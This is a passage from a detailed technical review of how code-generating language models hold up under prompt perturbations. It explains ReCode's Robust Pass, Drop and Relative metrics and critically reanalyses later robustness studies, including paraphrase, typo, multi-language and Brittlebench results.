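| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 53.3% |

The small model scores 100% because the test contained only functions it had named correctly. CodeLlama's result is based on 90 functions, and Zhang and colleagues advise caution about it because the model tended to explain the code instead of naming the function.

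The paper does not compare the other figures, which suggest substantial transfer, with the effect of random changes of the same kind. Any five print statements and dead branches might have caused about as many errors. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues altered only the instructions, and GPT-4 got 8% of its previously correct answers wrong. So part of the 21% may come from general instability rather than from fitting the attack to the small model.

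Choosing a name from a list is also closer to classification than to writing code. There is little evidence from models that write text. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues replaced identifiers to attack models that write comments, and report that their examples transferred between models better than those from the attacks they compared against. Jha and Reddy also call CodeAttack "transferable", but they mean that the method works on several tasks and languages, not that an example found on one model fools another.

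For models that write programs, DegradePrompter comes closest to testing whether attacks transfer between models, because every model received the same added lines. These lines lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's HumanEval score by a quarter and GPT-4o's by less than 3%. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote them without testing them on any target, so the results show that some prompts are hard for many models, but not that a weakness found by searching one model exists in another.

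## How does ReCode measure robustness, and what did it find?

ReCode, the benchmark that the `removeLowercase` example comes from, applies a fixed list of changes to HumanEval and MBPP prompts, mostly at random, and runs the tests on the programs the model writes. It doesn't search for changes that make a particular model fail. Wang and colleagues left such attacks, which are guided by the model's answers, to future work.

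### The four groups of changes

Wang and colleagues count over 30 changes but list 28 in their results. ReCode makes five versions of each prompt when a change involves chance, and only one when it doesn't, such as when a docstring is put into the past tense. The last column of the table gives the largest number of different versions that a problem can have in each group.

| Group | Kinds of change | Example | Versions per problem |
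|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 10 | "at least 4" becomes "ar leasy 4" | 38 |
| Function name | 6 | `find_char_long` becomes `findCharLong` | 26 |
| Code syntax | 6 | `a < b` becomes `b > a` | 26 |
| Code format | 6 | The docstring becomes a block of comments | 10 |

The docstring changes come from NL-Augmenter, a library for altering English text. Used without restrictions, the library could damage code inside a description, for example by turning `a[][]` into `[a][]`. ReCode therefore first parses the prompt and the reference solution to find function, variable and type names, and leaves those names unchanged in the description. When ReCode renames the function, it also updates the name in the worked examples.

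Most of these prompts contain only a signature and a docstring, which leaves little code for syntax and format changes to alter. For these two groups of changes, ReCode therefore adds the first half of the reference solution to the prompt and asks the model to finish it. For example, one MBPP task is to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. The prompt includes the loop that removes the first occurrence, and the model has to write the rest.

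The syntax changes insert dead code, convert between `for` and `while` loops, swap the two sides of a comparison, or rename the most frequent variable. The new name can be `VAR_0`, a random string such as `z5`, or a name suggested by CodeBERT. The format changes add blank lines, replace spaces with tabs, split the longest line, or convert the docstring to comments.

CodeGen-16B-mono solved 55% of HumanEval problems when given half the solution but only 31% without it, so each pair of groups has its own baseline.

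### Robust Pass, Robust Drop and Robust Relative

Robust Pass extends pass@k to several versions of the same prompt. Suppose ReCode makes s versions of prompt x, and the model writes n programs for each. Let r be the number of positions i, from 1 to n, for which the i-th program passes the tests on every version. Robust Pass is pass@k with r in place of the number of correct programs:

$$\text{RP}_s@k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \binom{n-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

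In the main experiments, the model always chooses its most likely next token and writes one program per prompt, so n and k are both 1. Robust Pass is then the share of problems the model solves in every version. For a group of changes, a problem counts only if the model solves every version produced by every kind of change in the group.

Robust Drop is the relative loss of accuracy:

$$\text{RD}_s@k = \frac{\text{pass}@k - \text{RP}_s@k}{\text{pass}@k}$$

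Robust Relative counts changes in both directions. Let RC⁻ be the number of problems that the model solves from the original prompt but fails on at least one version. Let RC⁺ be the number that it fails originally but solves on at least one version. With N problems in total,

$$\text{RR}_s@1 = \frac{RC^- + RC^+}{N}$$

CodeGen-16B-mono solved 50 of the 164 HumanEval problems, a pass@1 of 0.305. Under docstring changes, its Robust Pass was 0.128, or 21 problems. Its Robust Drop was therefore 29/50, or 58%. Its Robust Relative was 35.37%, so the outcome changed on 58 problems.

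If the 21 problems all belong to the original 50, the model lost 29 problems and gained 58 − 29 = 29. They may not all belong, because Robust Pass doesn't require success on the original prompt. Each problem that the model failed in its original form but solved in every altered version would add one to the losses and take one from the gains. This does happen for single kinds of change. When ReCode put the docstrings into the future tense, CodeGen-16B-mono solved 51 problems instead of 50.

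One failure among up to 38 versions is enough to lose a problem, and one success is enough to gain one, so the equal numbers don't mean that the changes help as often as they hurt. On the same assumption, trying every version and keeping the best program would solve 79 problems (48%), while requiring every version to work would reduce that to 21 (13%).

### Results for the models of 2022

Wang and colleagues tested nine open models with 1 to 16 billion parameters: six versions of CodeGen, two of InCoder, and GPT-J. The table gives the full scores for CodeGen-16B-mono, the most accurate of the nine, and the average Robust Drop for all of them.

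| Benchmark and group | Original pass@1 | Robust Pass | Robust Drop | Robust Relative | Mean drop, nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, docstring | 30.5% | 12.8% | 58% | 35% | 61% |
| HumanEval, function name | 30.5% | 21.3% | 30% | 20% | 42% |
| HumanEval, syntax | 54.9% | 15.9% | 71% | 47% | 73% |
| HumanEval, format | 54.9% | 35.4% | 36% | 25% | 43% |
| MBPP, docstring | 40.7% | 16.3% | 60% | 47% | 75% |
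| MBPP, function name | 40.7% | 27.9% | 31% | 25% | 47% |
| MBPP, syntax | 57.1% | 3.8% | 93% | 67% | 93% |
| MBPP, format | 57.1% | 40.3% | 29% | 25% | 46% |

ReCode reports a mean drop of 93% for syntax changes on MBPP, but its nine separate results average 96%, so one of the paper's tables probably contains a small error.

Inserting dead code, one of the six syntax changes, causes nearly all of the drop that leads Wang and colleagues to conclude that code generators are most sensitive to syntax. On MBPP, dead code alone lowered every model's score by 90% to 95%, while no other syntax change lowered any model's score by more than 48%. On HumanEval, CodeGen-16B-mono scored exactly as low with dead code alone as with all six changes together. Changing the type of loop lowered its score by only 2%, swapping operands by 7%, and renaming a variable by between 6% and 14%.

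The dead code is either a loop that runs zero times or a condition that is always false, and its body is copied from nearby statements. In one example, CodeGen-16B-mono correctly completed a half-written HumanEval function that converts a number to another base. ReCode then inserted the loop `for _i_3 in range(0):` with `return ret` as its body where the model was to continue. The model wrote an empty line and stopped. Wang and colleagues suggest that the inserted `return` misled it, and they note that dead code does the most harm when the model has to continue right after it.

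This is a real failure, since the inserted loop does nothing. But programmers rarely write loops that run zero times, so the 93% is weak evidence of how the models would handle ordinary edits. The inserted code also seems to make up more of the prompt on MBPP than on HumanEval, since the syntax part of CodeBLEU scores the changed code's similarity to the original at 0.72 on MBPP and 0.85 on HumanEval. This may explain part of the difference between the two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to MBPP's more varied code style, which sometimes includes single-space indentation.

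Even a blank line in the prompt could cause a model to write incorrect code. In another HumanEval problem, the model has to square some entries of a list, cube others, leave the rest unchanged and return the sum. Given the half-written function with a blank line at the end, CodeGen-16B-mono wrote the code for cubing but left out the branch that keeps the remaining entries.

Larger models gave mixed results. Between the 2-billion and 16-billion-parameter versions of CodeGen-mono, average Robust Pass rose from 17.4% to 21.7%, but average Robust Relative also rose, from 27.9% to 35.9%. Wang and colleagues read the second increase as a sign that larger models may overfit. A simpler explanation is that Robust Relative divides by all the problems, including those the model never solves, so a model that solves more problems can also lose more. Averaged over the eight rows of the table, Robust Drop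 was 50% for the 2-billion-parameter model, 57% for the 6-billion one and 51% for the 16-billion one, so the largest model solved more problems than the smallest but lost about the same share of them.

Among the models with 6 billion parameters, CodeGen had higher Robust Pass scores than InCoder and GPT-J in most comparisons. Wang and colleagues think CodeGen's more diverse training data may be the reason, but they didn't test this separately, and the models differ in other ways.

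### How small effects add up

The ten kinds of docstring change had very different effects. The table shows how each one, applied alone, affected CodeGen-16B-mono. The examples come from a prompt that asks for all words of at least four characters in a string.

| Docstring change | Example | Drop, HumanEval | Drop, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into German and back | "all words in a string at least 4 characters long" | 20% | 5% |
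| Mistyped letters | "Wrihe a function" | 38% | 31% |
| Random capitals | "WriTe a fUnctiOn" | 42% | 35% |
| Different word endings | "Writes a functions to found all word" | 12% | 2% |
| Swapped letters | "elast 4 chraacters" | 32% | 25% |
| Added synonyms | "find discover all words" | 26% | 29% |
| Replacement by synonyms | "in a chain" | 34% | 43% |
| Past tense | "words which was" | 0% | 1% |
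| Future tense | "words which will be" | −2% | 2% |
| Added or missing spaces | "w hichare" | 42% | 29% |

The group score is lower than any of these suggest, because a problem counts only if the model solves every version. The ten kinds of change produce at most 38 different versions of a problem, five for each of the seven kinds that involve chance and one for each of the other three. If each version had an independent 2% chance of making the model fail, then with 38 versions only 46% (0.98³⁸) of the problems it originally solved would still count as solved.

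If failures under the ten kinds of change were independent, multiplying the survival rates in the HumanEval column (0.80, 0.62, 0.58 and so on) would give the share of solved problems that survive all ten, about 5%, or two or three of the 50. In fact 21 survived, so the failures must fall largely on the same problems. The model gets some problems wrong under many different changes and solves others reliably.

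On MBPP, none of the six kinds of change to function names lowered CodeGen-16B-mono's score by more than 6%, and two raised it slightly. Together, they lowered it by 31%. Each change broke some programs and repaired others, so its net effect was small, but the group score counts a problem as failed if any of the changes broke it.

The switch from `find_char_long` to `findCharLong` shows this most clearly. It has only one version, so the problems can be counted without the assumption used above. CodeGen-16B-mono solved 396 of the 974 MBPP problems with the original names and 397 with the new ones, but the outcome changed on 69 problems. With the new names, the model failed 34 problems it had solved before, about one in twelve, and solved 35 it had failed. The average hides these changes because the losses and gains nearly cancel out.

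Of these changes, translation into German and back is the closest to an ordinary rewording, and it lowered the model's score by 20% on HumanEval and 5% on MBPP. A Robust Drop of 58% doesn't mean that the model will fail 58% of the time when a programmer rewords a request.

The groups also can't be compared directly, because they contain different numbers of versions. If every version had the same independent 2% chance of causing failure, the drop would be 54% for the docstring group, 41% for the function name group and 18% for the format group. Comparing CodeGen-16B-mono's 36% drop for format changes on HumanEval with its 58% drop for docstring changes therefore understates its relative sensitivity to format changes.

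Using more random versions per change makes the drop even larger, but testing takes proportionally more computation. Wang and colleagues tried one to ten versions with CodeGen-16B-mono and recommend five as a compromise.

Robust scores also depend on how the model picks its tokens. In another experiment on HumanEval, Wang and colleagues used only one version of each change but let the model sample its output at random. The model's drop for function names was between 36% and 41%, compared with 30% with five versions and no sampling. The extra failures probably come from sampling noise. Robust scores are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same changes, number of versions and sampling method.

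Robust Drop stayed nearly constant when Wang and colleagues increased k, the number of attempts, because pass@k and Robust Pass rose in about the same proportion. Robust Relative rose, because more attempts give more chances for an outcome to change.

### Do the changed prompts keep their meaning?

Wang and colleagues asked programmers whether 150 altered prompts kept their meaning. They also had five people rate how natural 300 original and altered prompts looked, scoring each 1 if it was natural, 0.5 if it was possible but rare, and 0 if it was unnatural. Original prompts averaged 0.92 on both HumanEval and MBPP. Altered prompts scored lower, averaging 0.75 on HumanEval and 0.80 on MBPP, mainly because of typing errors and random capitals. The raters agreed less about naturalness (a Fleiss kappa of 0.36) than about meaning (0.52).

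The average meaning score was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is exactly preserved and 0.5 slightly changed. That would be reassuring for a robustness score based on averages, but a single version with a changed meaning can determine a worst-case score. If the 10% of pairs that most raters did not judge exactly preserved were spread evenly and independently, 98% of problems would have at least one version with a changed meaning among the 38 in the docstring group.

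Some of the problems the model "lost" were probably ones where ReCode had damaged the description. But a slight change of meaning won't always make the model fail, since the worked examples in the prompt still show what the function should do. The rate for docstrings could also be higher or lower than 10%, because Wang and colleagues don't break the ratings down by kind of change.

The paper's own examples support this. In one, synonym replacement turned "string", which in programming means a piece of text, into "chain". Of the docstring changes, synonym replacement hurt CodeGen-16B-mono most on MBPP, so part of the model's 43% drop may be due to bad synonyms rather than a weakness of the model.

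Other examples are ugly but clear. A reader can easily recover the task from "Writes a functions to found all word", and this kind of change lowered the model's score by only 2% on MBPP. Random capitals lowered the score by 35%, even though they don't change a sentence's meaning. That is good evidence that the model is fragile, though few people type that way. Wang and colleagues set the share of capitalised letters so that most raters called the result possible but rare.

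Typing errors fall somewhere in between. One HumanEval docstring asks for the decimal part of a number. After ReCode's changes, it contained at least six misspelt words, including "decimposev", "wnaller" and two in "Retuxn the decimal pert". CodeGen-16B-mono wrote a function that adds the whole and decimal parts, which gives back the original number. The task was still recognisable, and the prompt still included an example in which 3.5 gives 0.5. But a programmer who made that many errors in one short description would probably notice some of them.

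Damage to the prompt can't explain every failure, because at least one altered prompt was better than the original. An MBPP description asks whether all the numbers "are different from each other are not". Translating it into German and back corrected the grammar, so that it asked whether all numbers "differ from each other". InCoder-6B solved the original version but reversed the logic on the corrected one, returning true when the list contains duplicates.

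Wang and colleagues also checked the docstrings automatically by comparing embeddings of the original and altered sentences, which had an average similarity of 0.93. This check misses some important differences, because it gave random capitals a similarity of 1.00 and synonym replacement 0.84 on MBPP, so even a sentence about a "chain" could pass as a close match. They consider the human ratings more reliable.

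### Later models

The tables above describe models from 2022 that failed most HumanEval problems even before any change. More recent results cover only a few models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation by one of ReCode's authors, reprints the original scores without adding newer models.

*Granite Code Models* (2024), IBM's report on its own open models, gives Robust Pass scores on HumanEval for 16 models. These look far higher than the 2022 scores, especially for syntax, but IBM probably combined the results for different kinds of change in a different way. The first row below shows CodeGen-16B-mono's 2022 results combined as Wang and colleagues did, by requiring success on every kind of change. The second row shows the average of that model's separate scores for each kind. The other rows are from IBM's report.

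| Model | Docstring | Function name | Syntax | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B-mono, all kinds required | 12.8% | 21.3% | 15.9% | 35.4% |
| CodeGen-16B-mono, average over kinds | 23.0% | 28.9% | 44.8% | 51.4% |
| StarCoderBase-15B | 26.6% | 30.7% | 44.3% | 52.2% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 36.9% | 43.9% | 60.4% | 70.2% |
| Granite-34B-Code-Base | 36.3% | 44.4% | 59.2% | 68.2% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 33.1% | 38.0% | 54.7% | 64.4% |

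StarCoderBase's scores closely match the second row, not the first, which suggests that IBM's figures are averages. If so, StarCoder2 still scored higher than CodeGen in every group, but by much less than the first row would suggest. IBM's table doesn't include scores on the unaltered prompts, so it can't show whether the newer models were more robust or just solved more problems. It also lists identical scores for StarCoderBase-3B and CodeGemma-2B in all four groups, so at least one of those rows is probably a mistake.

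The most recent ReCode scores appear to be in *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026). They trained models with 7 billion parameters to compare ways of reading text. One model reads ordinary tokens, and another reads raw bytes, so it processes each character separately. Two "proxy" models train mostly on compressed text but read raw bytes when in use. The table gives pass@1 on unaltered HumanEval prompts and Robust Pass averaged over the four groups.

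| Model | pass@1 | Average Robust Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 32.9% | 14.9% |
| Bytes | 26.2% | 18.7% |
| Proxy, trained on tokens and bytes | 32.9% | 19.1% |
| Proxy, trained on neurally compressed text and bytes | 30.5% | 19.8% |

The token model solved more of the original problems than the byte model, but fewer when it had to solve every version of a problem. They differed most in the format group, where the token model lost a lot and the byte and proxy models lost little. All four models still had large drops under syntax changes. For comparison, CodeGen-16B-mono had an average Robust Pass of 21.4% on HumanEval in 2022, with a similar pass@1 of 30.5%. If both studies combined the changes in the same way, the new token model was less robust than a model more than three years older, though the new model was less than half the size.

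Zheng and colleagues also tried adding whitespace to the end of each HumanEval prompt, much as one of ReCode's format changes does. A single newline cut the token model's pass@1 from 34% to 3%, and two newlines cut it to zero, but a newline followed by three spaces had almost no effect. The proxy model's pass@1 stayed between 31% and 34% throughout. Some of the format failures on ReCode may therefore have come from how a prompt's last characters are split into tokens rather than from difficulty understanding the code.

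There seems to be no published ReCode score for a frontier model. Researchers have adopted ReCode's methods more widely than the benchmark itself. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* reuses all three scores, and *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) applies Robust Pass to translation from C to Rust. CodeFort trains models to withstand ReCode's changes.

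The closest evidence on stronger models comes from *TREAT* (2025), which used a different set of meaning-preserving changes to code. On average, GPT-4o's score fell by 21%, DeepSeek-V3's by 28%, and Claude Sonnet 4's by 6.5%. GPT-5, which scored 99.5 on the original code, had no average drop. These are average drops for each kind of change, so they can't be compared with ReCode's worst-case figures, and they can hide failures that are offset by gains. GPT-5's original score left almost no room for such gains, so its result is better evidence of robustness than a zero drop would be for a weaker model.

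## How much does the wording of the task matter to later models?

ReCode alters task descriptions by fixed rules, which often produces sentences that few programmers would write. Paraphrases are closer to ordinary use, where people describe the same task in different words. In *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques* (2023), Mastropaolo and colleagues gave paraphrased task descriptions to GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant. According to Paul and colleagues, Mastropaolo's team made the paraphrases with PEGASUS, a neural network that rewrites text, and by translating each description into French and back.

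Three studies from 2025 tested a wider range of changes on open models. Their results differ on which changes do the most harm, and random sampling accounts for part of the effects that two of them measured.

### Ten ways to change a prompt

The first study, *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), is by a different group from the one behind ReCode. It changed HumanEval's prompts in ten ways, producing 12,834 variants. Five models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters wrote ten programs for each variant, and the table gives their average pass@1 in percent.

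| Change | DeepSeek-Coder | Llama 3.1 | CodeLlama | CodeGen | InCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 57.6 | 22.0 | 21.8 | 7.9 |
| Typos in the description | 65.4 | 57.5 | 18.9 | 18.7 | 7.1 |
| Synonyms in the description | 65.2 | 57.6 | 17.7 | 18.3 | 6.3 |
| Description paraphrased by GPT-4o | 60.1 | 54.1 | 19.0 | 19.3 | 6.3 |
| Description "improved" by GPT-4o | 60.2 | 54.5 | 41.7 | 19.2 | 6.9 |
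| Typos in the function name | 67.2 | 57.4 | 19.1 | 19.6 | 6.3 |
| Synonyms in the function name | 64.8 | 55.1 | 18.1 | 17.8 | 5.6 |
| Typos in variable names | 68.9 | 58.5 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 7.0 |
| Synonyms in variable names | 70.1 | 59.8 | 16.2 | 16.3 | 4.5 |
| Examples added | 62.5 | 50.4 | 14.7 | 14.9 | 4.5 |
| Examples removed | 56.3 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 7.2 |

Paraphrasing the description lowered DeepSeek-Coder's score by nearly 8 points and Llama 3.1's by over 3. Typos and synonyms lowered DeepSeek-Coder's score by less than 3 points and did not change Llama 3.1's. The three weaker models lost between 10% and 20% of their scores under all three changes, with no clear order among them.

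CodeLlama's score nearly doubled with the "improved" descriptions while every other model's fell, which may be a mistake in the data. The rise to 70.1 with new variable names may also be misleading. Many parameters have no synonyms, so that change produced only 740 variants instead of the usual 1,640 or so, and the average covers a different mix of problems from the first row.

Wang and colleagues (2025) also measured how far each variant's pass rate was from the original's, in either direction. For DeepSeek-Coder, the average difference ranged from 9 to 18, apparently in percentage points, depending on the kind of change. They treat the nonzero differences as evidence that the changes affect correctness. But the models' output was sampled at a fairly high temperature (0.8), so differences would appear even without any change. If a model solves a problem half the time, two batches of ten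 programs from the same prompt will differ by about 18 points on average. Noise doesn't explain as well why paraphrases moved DeepSeek-Coder's pass rates by 17 points and typos in variable names by only 9, so the wording probably had some effect of its own.

The same problem affects their other main result. When they kept only the best variant of each problem, DeepSeek-Coder's score rose to 78% or 79% for nine of the ten kinds of change. They conclude that a benchmark with one prompt per problem understates what models can do, but picking the luckiest of ten batches from a single prompt would also raise the score. Removing examples was the only change that brought no rise, and it has just one variant per problem, so there was nothing to pick from.

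### Other programming languages

*A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* applied ReCode's changes to Java, C++ and JavaScript versions of HumanEval. It tested two sizes each of InCoder and CodeGen, from 1 to 6 billion parameters, and these models solved only 2% to 16% of the original problems. The table shows the effect of changing the description, averaged over the four models.

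| Language | Pass@1, original | Pass@1, all variants | Drop if all five variants must pass | Drop if three of five must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 10.5% | 9.1% | 68% | 15% |
| C++ | 12.2% | 11.7% | 48% | 14% |
| JavaScript | 12.5% | 10.4% | 61% | 21% |

Over all languages and variants, these models' average pass rate fell only from 11.7% to 10.4%, although the strict score makes them look extremely fragile. With baselines this low, losing a few problems can also produce a large percentage drop. InCoder-1B solved four of the 164 Java problems, so a 100% drop means that it lost those four.

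Much of the drop in the strict score is probably sampling noise. A description has only one past-tense version, so the five "variants" should be identical. In ReCode this change lowered CodeGen-16B-mono's score by at most 1%, but in this study it lowered the strict score by 54% on average. The other two changes with only one version, the future tense and translation into another language and back, lowered it by 50% and 51%. These are the three smallest drops among the ten changes to descriptions. The strict score may therefore drop by about 50% whenever these models have to solve the same prompt five times. One passage of the study describes always choosing the most likely token, but another gives a temperature of 0.2. Only the second setting could produce different programs from identical prompts.

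The study concludes that C++ is the most fragile of the three languages. This holds when models complete half-written code, where syntax changes lowered the strict score by 61% in C++, 44% in JavaScript and 39% in Java. But C++ lost the least when the description changed.

A larger set of tests removed some of that advantage. The researchers translated these tests from Python, which raised the average from about 7 per problem to over 700. The strict drop for C++ then rose from 48% to 60%, the same as for JavaScript. In one case, CodeGen was given a back-translated description and wrote a recursive function for the nth Fibonacci number. The function passed the original tests but timed out on the 90th number.

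Rewording also altered many programs that were already wrong. With the changed descriptions, the share of CodeGen-6B's Java programs that failed to compile rose from 5% to 22%, while the share that passed the tests fell only from 16% to 13%.

### Letters, words and sentences

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, sorted changes by whether they affect single characters, words or whole sentences. They tested CodeGen, InCoder, GPT-J, CodeLlama and Llama 3 on prompts based on HumanEval and MBPP. Of these prompts, 62% contained only a description, the imports and the function's opening line, and the rest also included part of the code.

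Changes to sentences affected the models' performance least, while changes to words seriously reduced it. Changes to single characters had mixed effects. Liu and colleagues also found that Llama 3, a general-purpose model, was more robust in some situations than CodeLlama, a model trained specially for code.

The multi-language results fit this order. Averaged over models and languages, translating a description into another language and back lowered the strict score by 51%, compared with 60% for replacing words with synonyms and 61% for mistyped letters. This is only weak evidence, because the last two changes had five versions and so more chances to cause a failure.

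DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3.1 showed the opposite pattern, losing more from paraphrases than from typos or synonyms. Differences in method may explain the conflict as well as differences between the models do, because sentence-level changes can vary greatly in size. Translating a sentence into another language and back often returns nearly the same sentence. Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for ten different rewrites of every description, so some had to differ more from the original.

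### Rewording a task and changing what it says

A paraphrase can also lose information. One HumanEval task asks for a string of the numbers from 0 to n "inclusive", separated by spaces. Wang and colleagues (2025) present as faithful a paraphrase that asks for "numbers from 0 to n separated by spaces". Python's `range(n)` stops just before n, so without the word "inclusive" a model could easily leave out the last number. The worked examples still show the right behaviour, but the model has to infer it from them. Some of DeepSeek-Coder's 8-point loss may come from omissions like this one, or from the model having seen HumanEval's original wording during training. The study doesn't separate the two explanations.

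Several of the ten changes deliberately alter the information in the prompt. Removing the worked examples takes away part of the specification, and this lowered DeepSeek-Coder's score more than any other change. Adding examples gives the model some of the answers the unit tests check, because the researchers took the new examples from those tests. All five models still scored lower than with the original prompts, though this comparison also covers a different mix of problems. The "improved" descriptions were meant to be more accurate, but one changed a "string" of numbers to a "list" and dropped the statement that n is included.

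The same paper's opening example also changes the information in the prompt. The task is to list all the prefixes of a string, and the added sentence tells the model to avoid the empty string. This settles an ambiguity, because the empty string is a prefix of every string. The number of correct programs rose from three in ten to six in ten, but a difference at least that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time even if the added sentence had no effect.

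Other studies change or remove information in the prompt. Paul and colleagues describe an experiment in which Shirafuji and colleagues gave Codex problems with some terms reversed, such as "descending order" in place of "ascending order". This changes the correct program, so a model that repeats its old answer has missed the change. In Liguori and colleagues' work on assembly code, two of the three changes delete words, such as the verb that names the action, so they test how well a model guesses what is missing.

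A lower score shows a weakness in the model if the rewording is harmless, but if the new description leaves out a requirement, even a perfectly robust model would lose some points. The multi-language study stays closest to harmless changes, since it uses ReCode's rules for descriptions. One person rated 300 of its prompts and gave them an average similarity in meaning of about 0.95 out of 1. The ten-way study mixes both kinds of change, so an average over its ten changes has no clear interpretation.

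### How far can a description move before the program changes?

All these studies count failures over a set of changed prompts. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul and colleagues instead look for the smallest change that makes a model fail. Let t be the original description and let d(x, t) measure how far a paraphrase x is from it. The minimal distance to failure is

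$$\Delta(t) = \min\{\,d(x,t) : \text{the model fails on } x\,\}$$

They call a paraphrase safe if the model succeeds on it and on every paraphrase closer to t. The maximal safe distance is

$$\nabla(t) = \max\{\,d(x,t) : x \text{ is safe}\,\}$$

In work on images these two numbers coincide, because there is always another image slightly further away. Sentences are sparse: only a limited number of paraphrases lie within any given distance. Suppose a description has just four, with these made-up results:

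| Paraphrase | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | Success |
| B | 0.2 | Success |
| C | 0.5 | Failure |
| D | 0.6 | Success |

The maximal safe distance is 0.2 and the minimal distance to failure is 0.5. No paraphrase lies between them, so no experiment can locate the boundary more precisely. D doesn't count as safe because the model failed on a closer paraphrase. If the model succeeded on a fifth paraphrase, also at distance 0.5, the maximal safe distance would be 0.5 as well.

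To estimate the two distances, the method does the following for each task:

1. Find the five nearest neighbours of each word in GloVe, a set of word embeddings based on which words occur together.
2. Make paraphrases by replacing up to five words with their neighbours.
3. Sort the paraphrases by their distance from the original description.
4. Run the model on them in that order and stop at the first failure. Record the distance of that paraphrase and of the last success before it.

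The paper defines failure in two ways. In one passage, the new program fails if it behaves differently from the one the model wrote from the original description, and in another, if it behaves differently from a reference solution. Under the first definition, a model that misunderstood the original description but got a paraphrase right would count as failing.

The experiments used 900 Java tasks, 600 textbook and 300 real-world. The search needed only about 14 or 15 runs of the model per task. The table gives averages, with distances measured between sentence embeddings. The last two columns show how many words the first failing paraphrase had changed, depending on how the researchers sorted the paraphrases.

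| Model | Distance, last success | Distance, first failure | Words changed, sorted by embedding distance | Words changed, sorted by number of word edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Codex | 0.48 | 0.51 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.40 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Falcon | 0.38 | 0.41 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

When the search tries paraphrases with the fewest changed words first, it usually finds a failure after changing a single word, as the last column shows. Paul and colleagues conclude that a model will typically start to fail once two or three words have changed, but this result contradicts their claim that it will most probably survive a smaller change. The figure of two or three words comes from sorting by embeddings, which can rank a sentence with three changed words as closer to the original than a sentence with one.

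Robustness fell as tasks became harder. The researchers measured difficulty by cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of independent paths through the reference solution, and grouped the tasks into levels from 1 to 6. The correlation between a task's level and the embedding distance at the first failure was about −0.98 for all four models. This correlation appears to rest on six averages per model, and it indicates a steady decline but doesn't measure its size. The models were also less robust on multi-threading, regular expressions and data structures than on arrays and strings.

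Chance errors could produce some of this pattern. The algorithm runs the model only once on each paraphrase, so a 7% rate of random errors would stop the search after about 14 paraphrases on average, close to the number observed. Models also make more mistakes on harder programs, so the search would end sooner on those programs even if wording had no effect.

Bad paraphrases are another problem. For the task "Write a Java program to replace a specified character with another character", the second-nearest neighbour of "write" is "read", and the second-nearest neighbour of "character" is "protagonist". One generated version asks for a program to replace "a specified protagonist while another character". The researchers kept such sentences because users also make mistakes, but a user seems unlikely to make this one, so a model's failure on it is little evidence of how the model handles ordinary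 rewording.

The set of paraphrases was also incomplete. With five substitutes for every word, even the shortest description, which has 11 words, would have 1,430 versions with one or two words changed. The experiments used an average of 236 paraphrases per task, so they may have missed paraphrases closer to the original that cause failures.

All four models date from 2023 or earlier, although the researchers last revised the paper in November 2026. The measure would work on any newer model, since it needs only the model's output.

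### Frontier models and tests outside code

For stronger models, a useful comparison comes mostly from outside programming. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and other changes to six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, two leading commercial models of 2025. The table gives average accuracy and points lost. For paraphrases, it shows the worst result among three kinds of paraphrase, all written by GPT-4o.

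| Model | Original accuracy | Typos | Extra spaces inside the text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0.9 |

Except for GPT-5, these models hardly reacted to paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the questions easier by using more standard language. GPT-5's loss varied widely between the six tests, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points. The loss may not reflect a particular weakness to paraphrases, because adding spaces around punctuation also lowered GPT-5's score by 3.7 points. The typo settings were severe, giving each word a 50% chance of an error.

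The study also estimates how much of the variance in a model's results comes from the wording. Variance comes from the wording when a model answers only some versions of a question correctly, and from the questions when it gets one right in every version and another wrong in every version. Wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits because each model answered each version only once, so random errors count as effects of wording. They also depend on which changes the study made to the wording, and harsher typos would raise them.

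*Brittlebench* includes HumanEval results for only two models, Qwen 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and none for paraphrased prompts. Changes to words, such as typos and split words, cut Qwen's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied these changes into their programs, writing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which Python can't run. If the change had also split the parameter's name in the function's opening line, no continuation could have worked. ReCode avoids this problem by leaving names in the description unchanged. *Brittlebench* checked whether its changes preserved meaning only for the multiple-choice tests.

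The original scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-Coder, with a tenth of Llama's parameters, solved 68% of HumanEval in the ten-way study, so the prompt format may have been a poor fit for Qwen and Llama. Adding spaces, quotation marks or blank lines to the prompts, without changing any words, lowered Qwen's score to 30.7% and Llama's to 36.8%.

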